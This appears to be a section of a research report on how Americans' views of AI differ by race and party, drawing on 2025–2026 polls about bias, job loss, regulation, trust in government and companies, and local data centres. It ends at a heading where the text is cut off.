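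Black adults were less likely than white adults to expect harm from AI but no more likely to expect benefit, and many were unsure. Among Black adults, 27% had no view on AI's effect on their own lives, slightly more than the share who expected harm. Among people with a view, 36% of Black adults and 41% of white adults expected harm, a gap of 5 points, compared with 7 points when people without a view are included.

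Unfamiliarity with chatbots does not explain this uncertainty well. Black adults were about as likely as white adults to have heard a lot about chatbots (44% compared with 41%) and to use them every day. But people can know chatbots well without knowing how employers, hospitals and the police will use AI in 2046.

Most adults in all four groups, even the more optimistic ones, thought AI was advancing too quickly. The share was about six in ten or more among white, Hispanic and Asian adults, and more than half among Black adults.

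A differently worded poll found much more optimism. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports a January web survey in which 8,559 people said whether they were generally optimistic or pessimistic about AI's future development. Optimists outnumbered pessimists by 14 points among Black respondents, 12 among Asian respondents and 9 among Hispanic respondents, while White respondents were almost evenly split. White respondents were again the least optimistic, but Asian respondents did not stand out from Black and Hispanic respondents as they did in Pew's survey.

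Question wording affected answers more than race did. In the same survey, 18% of respondents were optimistic when Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, compared with 44% when it asked about AI's future development. The survey also found that adults under 35 were the most optimistic age group, the reverse of what Pew found with its probability panel. This is a reason to prefer Pew's figures on race too.

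### Biased decisions in hiring, health care and policing

An AI system that learns from past decisions can repeat the prejudices in them, so bias is the harm on which racial groups have the most obvious reason to differ. There is good evidence that AI bias occurs in hiring. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of AI recommendations about job applicants in which 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool appeared to be biased. Some people who applied for ten jobs through the same kind of games-based test got a "do not recommend" for all ten, and this happened more often than it would have if each company had judged applicants independently.

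Overall averages can hide racial bias in AI hiring tools. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The two patterns cancel out when averaged over all jobs.

Worry about bias in AI is common, though most surveys that compare races on it are a few years old. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, which draws on surveys from 2024, found that 55% of adults were extremely or very concerned about bias in AI. It also found that 40% thought the people who design AI take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 19% for Black adults' views and 17% for Hispanic adults' views. Respondents of different races mostly gave similar answers to these questions.

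*Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 2,039 adults from a probability panel. About two-thirds had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly. People who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.66 times the odds other patients had of trusting it, after controls for race, income, education and other traits. If 34% of other patients trusted their health system to use AI responsibly, that ratio would mean about 25% of those who had experienced discrimination did.

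In the same analysis, Black patients had 1.37 times white patients' odds of trusting the system to make sure an AI tool would not harm them, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trusting it to use AI responsibly. But Nong and Platt compared people with the same general trust in health care and the same experience of discrimination. If Black patients face more discrimination, their trust as a group may be no higher than white patients'. An older study cited in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found Black respondents more concerned than white respondents that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks.

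Recent surveys provide less evidence on policing. According to Biometric Update's *Predictably low trust by Black Americans in facial recognition in new poll*, a Pew survey published in 2022 found that Black Americans expected police facial recognition to target them more than it helped them. More recently, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, a civil rights organisation, held listening sessions around the country and gathered accounts of surveillance, immigration enforcement and unequal treatment by algorithms. Listening sessions cannot show how common these worries are.

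People also disagree about what a fair algorithm should do. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about choosing whom to interview for a job and the other about releasing defendants on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated everyone equally, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured groups that had suffered discrimination. Participants of every race approved of equal treatment and condemned favouritism towards the privileged.

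Participants split over the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities rated it as highly as one that treated groups equally, while members of the racial majority rated it as poorly as one that favoured privileged groups. In the hiring experiment, the split was between liberals and conservatives. Telling participants that past decisions had been unjust made no difference. Lima and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are disadvantaged. People who tell a pollster that they oppose biased AI can therefore want different systems.

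### Expecting to be replaced

A group's general optimism about AI also poorly predicts its concern about job loss. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll of workers for Groundwork Collaborative, 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expected AI to replace their job outright. If about 180 of the respondents were Black and 950 were white, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. But about two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work in general worse, with little difference by race.

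Low pay explains little of the gap. Workers earning under $50,000 were 5 points more likely than those earning $100,000 or more to expect to be replaced. Even if the low-paid share were 30 points higher among Black workers than white workers, and the high-paid share 30 points lower, pay would produce a gap of only 1.5 points. Occupation may matter more, but Groundwork Collaborative did not compare Black and white workers in similar jobs. The Leadership Conference's *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* reports that 91% of Black Americans see AI as a job threat. That is a much looser description than expecting to be replaced, and a figure for Black Americans alone cannot show that they worry more than other groups.

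Black Americans can be less negative about AI in general and still be more likely to expect it to replace them at work, because the optimists and those who fear for their jobs may be different people. In Pew's survey, 20% of Black adults expected AI to have a positive effect on their own lives. The 12% who expect it to take their job could all be among the other 80%.

### Support for rules against bias

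The most detailed recent figures on support for AI regulation by race come from a May 2026 survey for The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups. The survey covered three proposals: making companies prove that AI used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate; preventing discriminatory uses of AI; and testing systems for bias before use. Each cell shows the share strongly in favour, followed by the total share in favour.

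| Group | Companies must prove no discrimination | Prevent discriminatory uses | Test for bias before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% / 75% | 56% / 73% | 47% / 67% |
| Black | 62% / 81% | 62% / 76% | 53% / 69% |
| Latino | 55% / 69% | 59% / 73% | 57% / 69% |
| Asian American | 39% / 63% | 42% / 70% | 32% / 59% |
| Indigenous | 51% / 76% | 58% / 73% | 39% / 57% |

Every group favoured all three proposals. Black and white respondents differed by 6 points or less in overall support, but by 12 points in strong support for making companies prove that their systems do not discriminate. Asian Americans were the least likely to support any of the proposals strongly.

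The figures in *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026) may be inaccurate because the respondents came from an opt-in panel, and opt-in samples have been especially inaccurate for Hispanic adults. The sample included 252 Black and 168 Asian American respondents, and only half of them may have seen each proposal. If so, chance alone could produce gaps of about 10 points between Black and white respondents and 12 points between Asian and white respondents. Support was probably higher in every group because the questions did not mention drawbacks such as slower decisions or higher prices.

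Most Asian Americans in a better sample also wanted rules on AI. NCAPA and AAPI Data's *2026 AAPI Policy Priorities Survey* (2026) covered 1,336 Asian American and Pacific Islander (AAPI) adults from a probability panel, who could answer in English, Mandarin, Cantonese, Vietnamese or Korean. Of these, 68% said preventing racial bias in AI should be a high government priority, and 75% said the same of stopping AI from making final medical decisions. The survey included no other racial groups, so it cannot confirm that Asian Americans support such rules less than other people do.

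People who are optimistic about AI can also support rules for it. In the survey for The Leadership Conference, 81% of people who thought AI would help them wanted companies to prove that their systems do not discriminate, compared with 73% of those who thought it would harm them.

None of these questions measures whom people trust to regulate AI. In a poll of AAPI adults by AP-NORC (2025), only 12% were very confident in the government's ability to deal with discrimination in employment, and 11% in law enforcement.

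### Distrust of institutions and hope for fairer machines

Discrimination could affect attitudes to AI in two opposite ways. People who have met prejudice from employers, doctors or police officers may expect those institutions to use AI against them. They may also hope that a machine will treat them more fairly than people have.

Nong and Platt provide the clearest support for the first idea. They found that patients who had experienced discrimination trusted their health system less to use AI well. But discrimination alone cannot explain the differences between racial groups. White adults are the most negative about AI, and Asian Americans are the most positive, although many of them report discrimination. In the AP-NORC poll, seven in ten AAPI adults said they had experienced discrimination when applying for jobs, and just over half when dealing with the police or doctors.

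*Click to begin your digital interview* provides experimental evidence for the second idea. In its two experiments, participants took part in a digital job interview. They generally thought it less fair for an algorithm to make the decision, but those who had experienced discrimination tended to view algorithms more positively than those who had not. Telling participants that an organisation had chosen its decision-maker to prevent prejudice had no detectable effect.

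Another experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, suggests a reason. Participants saw AI as more impartial than people, but 77% still preferred a human to make a decision about them because they thought this gave them a better chance of getting the job. Someone who expects an interviewer to be prejudiced has less reason to expect that advantage, so impartiality becomes more attractive. *For Me or Against Me?* also reports that people generally think algorithms are less likely than humans to discriminate.

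Black Americans have been more doubtful than other groups that AI would make hiring fairer, but not pessimistic. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* (2023) asked adults who saw racial bias in hiring as a problem whether AI would make it better or worse. Capital B, a news organisation covering Black communities, reports that 47% of Black adults in this group expected an improvement and 20% expected bias to get worse. The share expecting an improvement was 54% among both white and Hispanic adults and 64% among Asian adults. Hope that AI will make hiring fairer therefore does not seem to rise simply with exposure to prejudice, since Black adults were the least hopeful.

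People who have faced discrimination may distrust institutions that use AI and still prefer algorithms to human decision-makers. A question about trusting a hospital to use AI responsibly mostly measures trust in the hospital. A question about whether an algorithm would be fairer than a manager compares AI with a person who may be prejudiced. The same patient could distrust the hospital and prefer its software to its receptionist. An experiment could test this by varying the institution (a bank or a community lender) and the decision-maker (a loan officer or an algorithm). It would support both ideas if people who have faced discrimination distrusted the bank whether a loan officer or an algorithm decided, but preferred the algorithm at each institution.

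Nonwhite Americans may also have higher expectations of what AI can do. In *From tools to thieves*, about 12,000 Americans described AI with a metaphor between May 2023 and August 2024. Nonwhite participants more often compared it to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine. Nonwhite participants' metaphors also presented AI as warmer and more competent, and people who described it that way trusted it more. These findings are consistent with greater hope about AI among nonwhite Americans but don't explain it. However, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that nonwhite participants were only slightly more inclined to trust a chatbot's answers.

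A simpler explanation may be that some groups find AI more useful. In a Pew survey reported by Seattle Medium, about 40% of Black teenagers found chatbots extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, compared with 30% of Hispanic and 20% of white teenagers. But Black adults are no more likely than white adults to expect AI to benefit them, so usefulness can't fully explain the differences in attitudes.

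### Why Asian Americans are more optimistic

Asian Americans are still more optimistic about AI after Pew controls for gender, age, income and education. Familiarity may be one reason, because Asian adults use chatbots far more than other groups do. In Pew's survey, 68% of Asian adults had heard a lot about chatbots, and 60% of those with jobs used them for work, compared with 36% or 37% of workers in other groups.

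A rough calculation suggests that AI use accounts for about a third of the difference between Asian and white adults. It applies the Annenberg Public Policy Center's results for heavy, light and non-users to Pew's figures for daily, less frequent and non-users. If attitudes depended only on use, about 20% of Asian adults and 14% of white adults would expect AI to have a positive effect on society. The actual figures were 30% and 15%. The true share may be less than a third, since people who are already optimistic choose to use AI more.

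Occupation could add a little to this, because Asian Americans are well represented in the technology industry and Pew did not control for occupation, but relatively few people of any race work in technology. Suppose 15% of Asian adults and 5% of white adults did, and that technology workers were 40 points more likely than others to be positive, roughly the gap between male AI experts and men in general. Technology jobs would account for 4 points of the 15-point difference. These jobs could have a larger indirect effect if people with relatives and friends in technology also come to see AI as a source of good careers.

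Many Asian Americans are immigrants who came to the United States to study or do skilled work. People who moved for opportunities in science or engineering may be unusually hopeful about technology, or may bring favourable views of it from the countries they left. Immigration in general is a weaker explanation, because many Hispanic adults are also immigrants, yet Hispanic adults are only slightly more positive than white adults. If the reason for moving matters, Asian immigrants who came for skilled work should be more optimistic than both refugees and Asian Americans born in the United States. Pew's published results do not separate these groups.

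Party and age do not explain why Asian, Black and Hispanic adults are less pessimistic about AI than white adults. These groups are on average younger than white adults and more likely to be Democrats, and both young adults and Democrats tend to be more negative about AI. Comparing people of the same age and party might therefore widen the racial gaps.

AAPI adults' optimism about AI is also unlikely to come from general cheerfulness. The *STAATUS Index 2026* (2026), a survey by The Asian American Foundation, found that worry was the most common feeling among AAPI adults, at 44%. Hope ranked first among white, Black and Hispanic adults, according to Samson, a journalist at the Asian American news site NextShark. AP-NORC's *AAPI Adults Identify Priorities and Expectations for 2026* (2026) also found that most AAPI adults were pessimistic about the country and the economy, though more positive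 about their own situation. Their optimism therefore seems to be about AI in particular, and perhaps about their own ability to benefit from it.

### Small samples and broad labels

Leaving out Asian adults who do not speak English probably makes Pew's Asian sample better educated and more comfortable with American technology companies, but this cannot explain the whole difference between Asian and white adults. If the survey missed a third of Asian adults, and none of them expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 20% of all Asian adults would still expect one, compared with 15% of white adults. Asian adults as a whole would be as negative as white adults only if 81% of the missing third expected harm.

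The label "Asian" also covers people whose families came from India, China, the Philippines, Vietnam and many other countries, and whose incomes, jobs and reasons for migrating differ widely. If 30% of a group is positive, the share could be 45% in one half of the group and 15% in the other. If Pew's 554 Asian respondents were divided evenly among six national origins, the gap between any two would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The labels "Hispanic" and "Black" are similarly broad, since each covers both recent immigrants and people whose families have been in the country for centuries.

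Many polls use even broader labels. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that AI use grew at a similar pace among Hispanic, white and "other" adults during 2025. Its "other" group combines Black and Asian Americans, although Pew found that Asian adults were about twice as likely as Black adults to use chatbots daily. Ipsos weighted Asian and Native American respondents together as "other" in its poll of workers for Groundwork, *American workers assess AI impact* (2026). Labels also sometimes differ between surveys. Pew counts people as Asian only if they give a single race and are not Hispanic, while Voss let respondents choose more than one race.

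Ordinary national polls include too few people from smaller racial and ethnic groups to measure their views reliably. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June web poll of 1,007 likely voters, of whom 65 were "Asian / Other" and 55 were Hispanic. Given the weighting implied by the poll's overall margin of error, a figure near 50% for either group could be wrong by 16 points or more through chance alone. Asian Americans could therefore appear to be the most optimistic group one month and the most pessimistic the next, even if nobody's views had changed.

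## Where Republicans and Democrats moved apart after 2024 and where they did not

Changes in party opinion are easier to track than changes among small racial groups because every national poll includes hundreds of Republicans and Democrats. Pollsters have repeated several questions about AI, and the answers show that the parties grew closer for a time in how much they worry about AI but split over how much they trust the people who govern and build it.

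### Concern about AI in daily life

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021. The national figure was 37%, which implies about 43% among Republicans if the parties were roughly equal in size. By 2023 concern had risen to 46% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans. In June 2025 it was 51% among Democrats and 50% among Republicans, a difference well within the margin of error.

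The gap closed mostly because the share of Republicans who were mainly concerned fell by 9 percentage points after 2023, while the share of Democrats rose by 5. Only about one in ten people in each party was more excited than concerned in 2025, so most of the Republicans who stopped being mainly concerned probably became equally excited and concerned.

In 2026 polls by other organisations, Democrats were more concerned about AI than Republicans. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the share who were very concerned was 21 points higher among Democrats, and the share who were at least somewhat concerned was 11 points higher. These results differ from Pew's partly because Pew's question does not measure how strongly people feel.

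The two pollsters also define the parties differently. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) reports independents separately, whereas Pew counts those who lean toward a party as part of that party. If Quinnipiac's independents were divided between the parties in the same proportions as Pew's leaners, and all independents held the same views, the gap on strong concern would shrink from 21 points to about 13, and the gap on any concern from 11 points to about 6. The actual gaps would probably be somewhat larger, because people who lean Democratic are likely to worry more than people who lean Republican.

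The nine months between Pew's June 2025 survey and Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll seem to matter less. On the questions Quinnipiac asked in both April 2025 and March 2026, the parties moved in the same direction. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 50% to 59% among Democrats and from 46% to 52% among Republicans. The share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 65% to 78% among Democrats and from 51% to 61% among Republicans. The gap between the parties grew by 3 points on each question, which could easily be due to chance.

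Quinnipiac's figures on people's own jobs look like an exception. In April 2025, 31% of employed Democrats and 16% of employed Republicans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. A year later the figures were 24% and 26%. The shift may be due to chance, because each poll included perhaps 200 workers from each party, and the change in the gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, about 48% of working Democrats and 31% of working Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

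A poll from October 2026 suggests that Democrats' greater worry does not depend on Quinnipiac's wording. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 46% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans were more anxious than hopeful about AI. As in Pew's poll, people could choose a good feeling, a bad one, or both equally. The parties were equally worried in 2025, but by late 2026 Democrats were probably modestly more worried than Republicans.

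### Confidence in the government and the parties

Views of the government's ability to regulate AI changed far more than views of AI itself. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to hold this view in 2024 but 13 points less likely in 2026. The national figure rose by only 5 points, from 62% to 67%.

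The reversal had happened by the spring of 2025. In a March 2025 survey, Pew found that 56% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans had little or no trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively. Pew asked about trust here rather than confidence, so the size of the gap is not strictly comparable with the other two. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

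Fox News polls show the same reversal. *Regulate AI?*, a 2023 story by Kasperowicz, described Republicans as far more doubtful than Democrats that the government could regulate AI properly. By June 2025, Fox News found that 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats were confident that it could. Yet the share of all voters who lacked confidence was 62% in that poll and 63% in early 2026, and Fox News described it as largely consistent since 2023.

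Republicans are still more divided about the government than trusting of it. Pew found that a clear majority, 61%, did not have much confidence in it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Democrats and independents were doubtful about government policy, while Republicans were generally split.

Republicans are also less sure of President Trump's handling of AI than of his overall performance. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in September 2026, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved of his handling of AI policy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended in early October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said that his administration was not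 taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

Doubts about the government have not given the Democratic Party a clear lead on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from September in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, though by less than the margin of error. Voters aged 18 to 29 preferred Democrats by 32 points, and those aged 45 to 64 preferred Republicans by 15. In the same month, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a significant Democratic advantage.

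In a September AP-NORC poll that offered "neither" as an answer, 39% of people said they trusted neither party to do a good job, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more (Labow). Only about half of the people in each party thought their own side was better equipped to handle AI (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

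### Whether the government is doing enough

Majorities of both parties say the government regulates AI too little, but Democrats are much more likely to say so. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said it was not doing enough.

Annenberg's 22-point gap and Quinnipiac's 29-point gap may differ only because the two polls classify independents differently. Annenberg, like Pew, groups independents who lean toward a party with that party, and Quinnipiac does not. If it had, its gap would have been between about 18 points (if all independents think alike) and 29 points, a range that includes Annenberg's figure.

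The gap between the parties was already large in the first wave of each series and has not clearly widened since. In Annenberg's surveys it was 24 points in the spring of 2026 and 22 in the summer, as the share answering "too little" rose slightly in both parties. In Quinnipiac's earlier wave, in April 2025, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough, a gap of 26 points. The 3-point increase since then is too small to distinguish from chance.

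Independents changed more than either party. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of independents who told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough rose from 67% to 80%, while it rose 5 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans. Independents stood between the parties at the start of that period but were much closer to Democrats by the end.

Some of the Republican figures reflect a lack of opinion. The share of Republicans with no view on whether the government was doing enough was 24% in April 2025 and 18% in March 2026. Among people with a view, the gap between the parties was about 16 points in 2025 and 22 points in 2026. That increase of about 6 points looks larger than 3 points, but its margin of error is about 10 points.

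Without an earlier wave, these two polls cannot show whether the gap existed before 2025. The closest comparison is the 2023 Fox News poll that Kasperowicz reported, in which 82% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans said it was at least somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI. An 11-point gap on importance in 2023 and a 26-point gap on performance in 2025 are consistent with a widening divide, but the two questions could have produced different gaps even in the same year, because people who agree that a task is important can disagree about how well the government is doing it.

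Most Republicans who do not want the government to do more about AI accept the present level of regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 31% of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount and 9% said it had done too much. Among Democrats, 12% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Opposition to AI regulation itself is therefore similarly rare in both parties.

Party gaps are somewhat narrower when pollsters ask what people want instead of how the government is performing. In October 2026, Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI, a gap of 13 points. The national share was 66%, up from 60% in December 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, as reported by 商傳媒, found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favoured stricter regulation, a gap of 19 points.

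Republicans and Democrats disagree less about federal and state power over AI than they do on many other issues. When Annenberg asked in the spring which level of government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% of each party chose the states. More Democrats (57%) than Republicans (47%) chose the federal government, but only because more Republicans were unsure.

### Safeguards on which the parties agree

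The gap almost disappears when pollsters ask about safety in general terms. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 1,002 registered voters had to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. Among them, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans picked protection, a gap about as large as its margin of error. *Trump and AI* found a similar gap in September, when 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation.

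Specific safeguards are also popular in both parties. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) describes a June poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stronger rules for AI. In the poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted AI systems to have a guaranteed off switch, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans opposed building powerful systems until people can control them, and 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety tests before release.

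These results could exaggerate the agreement, because few people will object to an off switch when nobody mentions its drawbacks. This objection applies less to a 2025 University of Maryland survey, reported in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Its respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation somewhat persuasive, but majorities of both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress.

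Naming the government as the regulator may reduce Republican support. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans told AIPI they favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before their release. The gap was 12 points, compared with none on mandatory tests. But the pattern is inconsistent, because Republicans were only 5 points less likely than Democrats to want Congress to address the danger of losing control of AI.

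The parties can also agree that a rule is needed but disagree about how strict it should be. Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should treat AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. Only 12% of each party wanted no regulation, but Democrats slightly preferred a complete ban to a disclosure requirement (45% to 41%), while Republicans preferred disclosure (51% to 32%).

The parties agree less on goals for AI policy other than safety. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party gave high priority to protecting workers and promoting innovation. But Republicans were more likely to stress economic growth and competition with countries such as China, and Democrats were more likely to stress the environment, Ortutay and Sanders report.

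Fear of China can turn a shared worry about AI into a disagreement about how fast to develop it. A Politico poll in September found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether slowing down was acceptable if the country might fall behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead, according to Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*.

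Most Republicans still favor caution over racing to stay ahead of China. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful AI development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, with Democrats more likely to do so than Republicans. But in the Fox News poll of May 2026, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

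### AI companies and their leaders

Democrats have lost confidence in AI companies as well as in the government. In 2024, Pew found that 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the share had risen to 65% among Democrats and fallen to 53% among Republicans. The national figure was 59% in both years because the two changes cancelled out.

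Quinnipiac's questions about business show the same pattern. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share saying that companies were not open enough about their use of AI rose from 81% to 84% among Democrats and fell from 69% to 67% among Republicans. Opinion changed more on whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Between 2025 and 2026, the share saying they did not rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 29% to 35% among Republicans. The gap therefore grew from 8 points to 19, although the margin of error for that increase is about 12 points. Most of the Democrats who changed their answer had probably been undecided, since the share of Democrats who did not know enough to say fell from 58% to 42%.

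The partisan gap varies by company. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known American brands, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. It was only 1 point for Anthropic, after the company had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Answers to a question about "AI companies" as a group therefore average over these differences.

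In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People can misremember their earlier opinions, so this is weaker evidence of change than two surveys a year apart. But it fits Pew's finding that Republicans have become less wary of the industry.

### Local data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in both parties. In both of its 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked respondents about building new data centres in their area.

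| Party and survey | Support | Neither | Oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, February–March | 16% | 27% | 57% | 37% |
| Democrats, June–July | 10% | 21% | 69% | 54% |
| Republicans, February–March | 28% | 33% | 39% | 24% |
| Republicans, June–July | 19% | 27% | 54% | 36% |

Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. Each increase has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so both are very likely to be real. A change in who answered cannot explain them, because opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who took both surveys, slightly more than in the samples as a whole. Since the parties moved together, the gap between them narrowed only slightly, from 18 points to 15.

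Opposition was higher in Quinnipiac's March poll, where 78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community, but the question had no neutral option. In Annenberg's survey that spring, a third of Republicans chose "neither". Many of them might have opposed the project without that option, so Quinnipiac's higher figure for Republicans does not contradict Annenberg's.

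Republicans seem less willing to support general limits on building data centres than to oppose one near them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 43% of Republican voters and 69% of Democratic voters supported limits, 商傳媒 reports. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats opposed a local data centre, though comparing separate polls is risky. A Republican may object to a nearby project, perhaps because of electricity bills, and still dislike a general limit.

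### The gaps by question and year

The next table gives the Democratic share minus the Republican share for each answer, in percentage points. A minus sign means Republicans gave the answer more often. Where a pollster asked twice in 2026, the table gives both results in order. Pew's 2025 figure on the government comes from the question about trust, and its other two figures come from the question about confidence.

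| Answer | Pollster | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew | −13 | – | 1 | – |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | – | – | 4 | 7 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | – | – | 14 | 17 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew | – | −16 | 18 | 13 |
| Government is not doing enough | Quinnipiac | – | – | 26 | 29 |
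| Government has done too little | Annenberg | – | – | – | 24, 22 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research | – | – | – | 13 |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | Fox News | – | – | – | 6 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly | Pew | – | −1 | – | 12 |
| AI's leaders do not represent my interests | Quinnipiac | – | – | 8 | 19 |
| Oppose a local data centre | Annenberg | – | – | – | 18, 15 |

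## Why a party gap on regulation opened

In 2026 Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say that the government was regulating AI too little, although the parties were closer in how much they worried about AI. Different expectations of AI explain little of the gap on regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. But in Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were only 5 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect harm. Even if that whole difference came from people holding the most negative view instead of the most positive, it would account for only 2 points of the 22-point gap on regulation.

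There are four main explanations for the gap. More than one can be right, but they lead to different predictions. Voters may be following party cues, with Trump's support for AI and deregulation moving Republicans towards his position and Democrats away from it. They may be judging whoever is in government, in which case the gap mostly reflects trust in the Trump administration. They may be applying older disagreements about government intervention to a new issue. Finally, the gap may not amount to lasting polarisation, because Republicans disagree among themselves.

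| Explanation | When the gap should open | What wording should widen it | Under a Democratic president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party cues | After party leaders take opposing positions | Naming Trump or a party | Lasts unless leaders change position |
| Trust in whoever governs | When power changes hands | Asking how well the government is doing | Reverses |
| Older disagreements | Before 2025, once proposals became specific | Asking about formal rules, agencies or racial equality | Stays about the same |
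| No lasting polarisation | It may come and go | Asking about leaders, but not about safeguards | Could narrow or reverse |

### What a link with party can show

Opinions on AI can follow party lines even when party leaders did not cause them. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians whom AI would help and harm, with questions about prices, product quality and whether AI would assist or replace workers. They used latent class analysis to sort the answers into types. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over those that help workers adapt, such as retraining. These beliefs already divided voters along party lines.

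Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, attributes the pattern to voters' tendency to adopt their leaders' views on new technology. A single survey cannot show this, because politicians read polls and may be following their voters. Some people may also have changed party because of AI, though few voters rank it among their main concerns.

A third possibility is that something else shapes both which party people support and what they think about AI regulation. Suppose party leaders have no influence, and 70% of people who generally favour government intervention want more AI regulation, compared with 40% of everyone else. If 75% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans favour intervention, about 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans will want more regulation, a gap of 15 points.

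Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether their opinions changed after a leader spoke, but the same news may have caused both the speech and the change. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing one policy to everyone, telling a random half that a party leader supports it, and comparing the answers.

### Following party leaders

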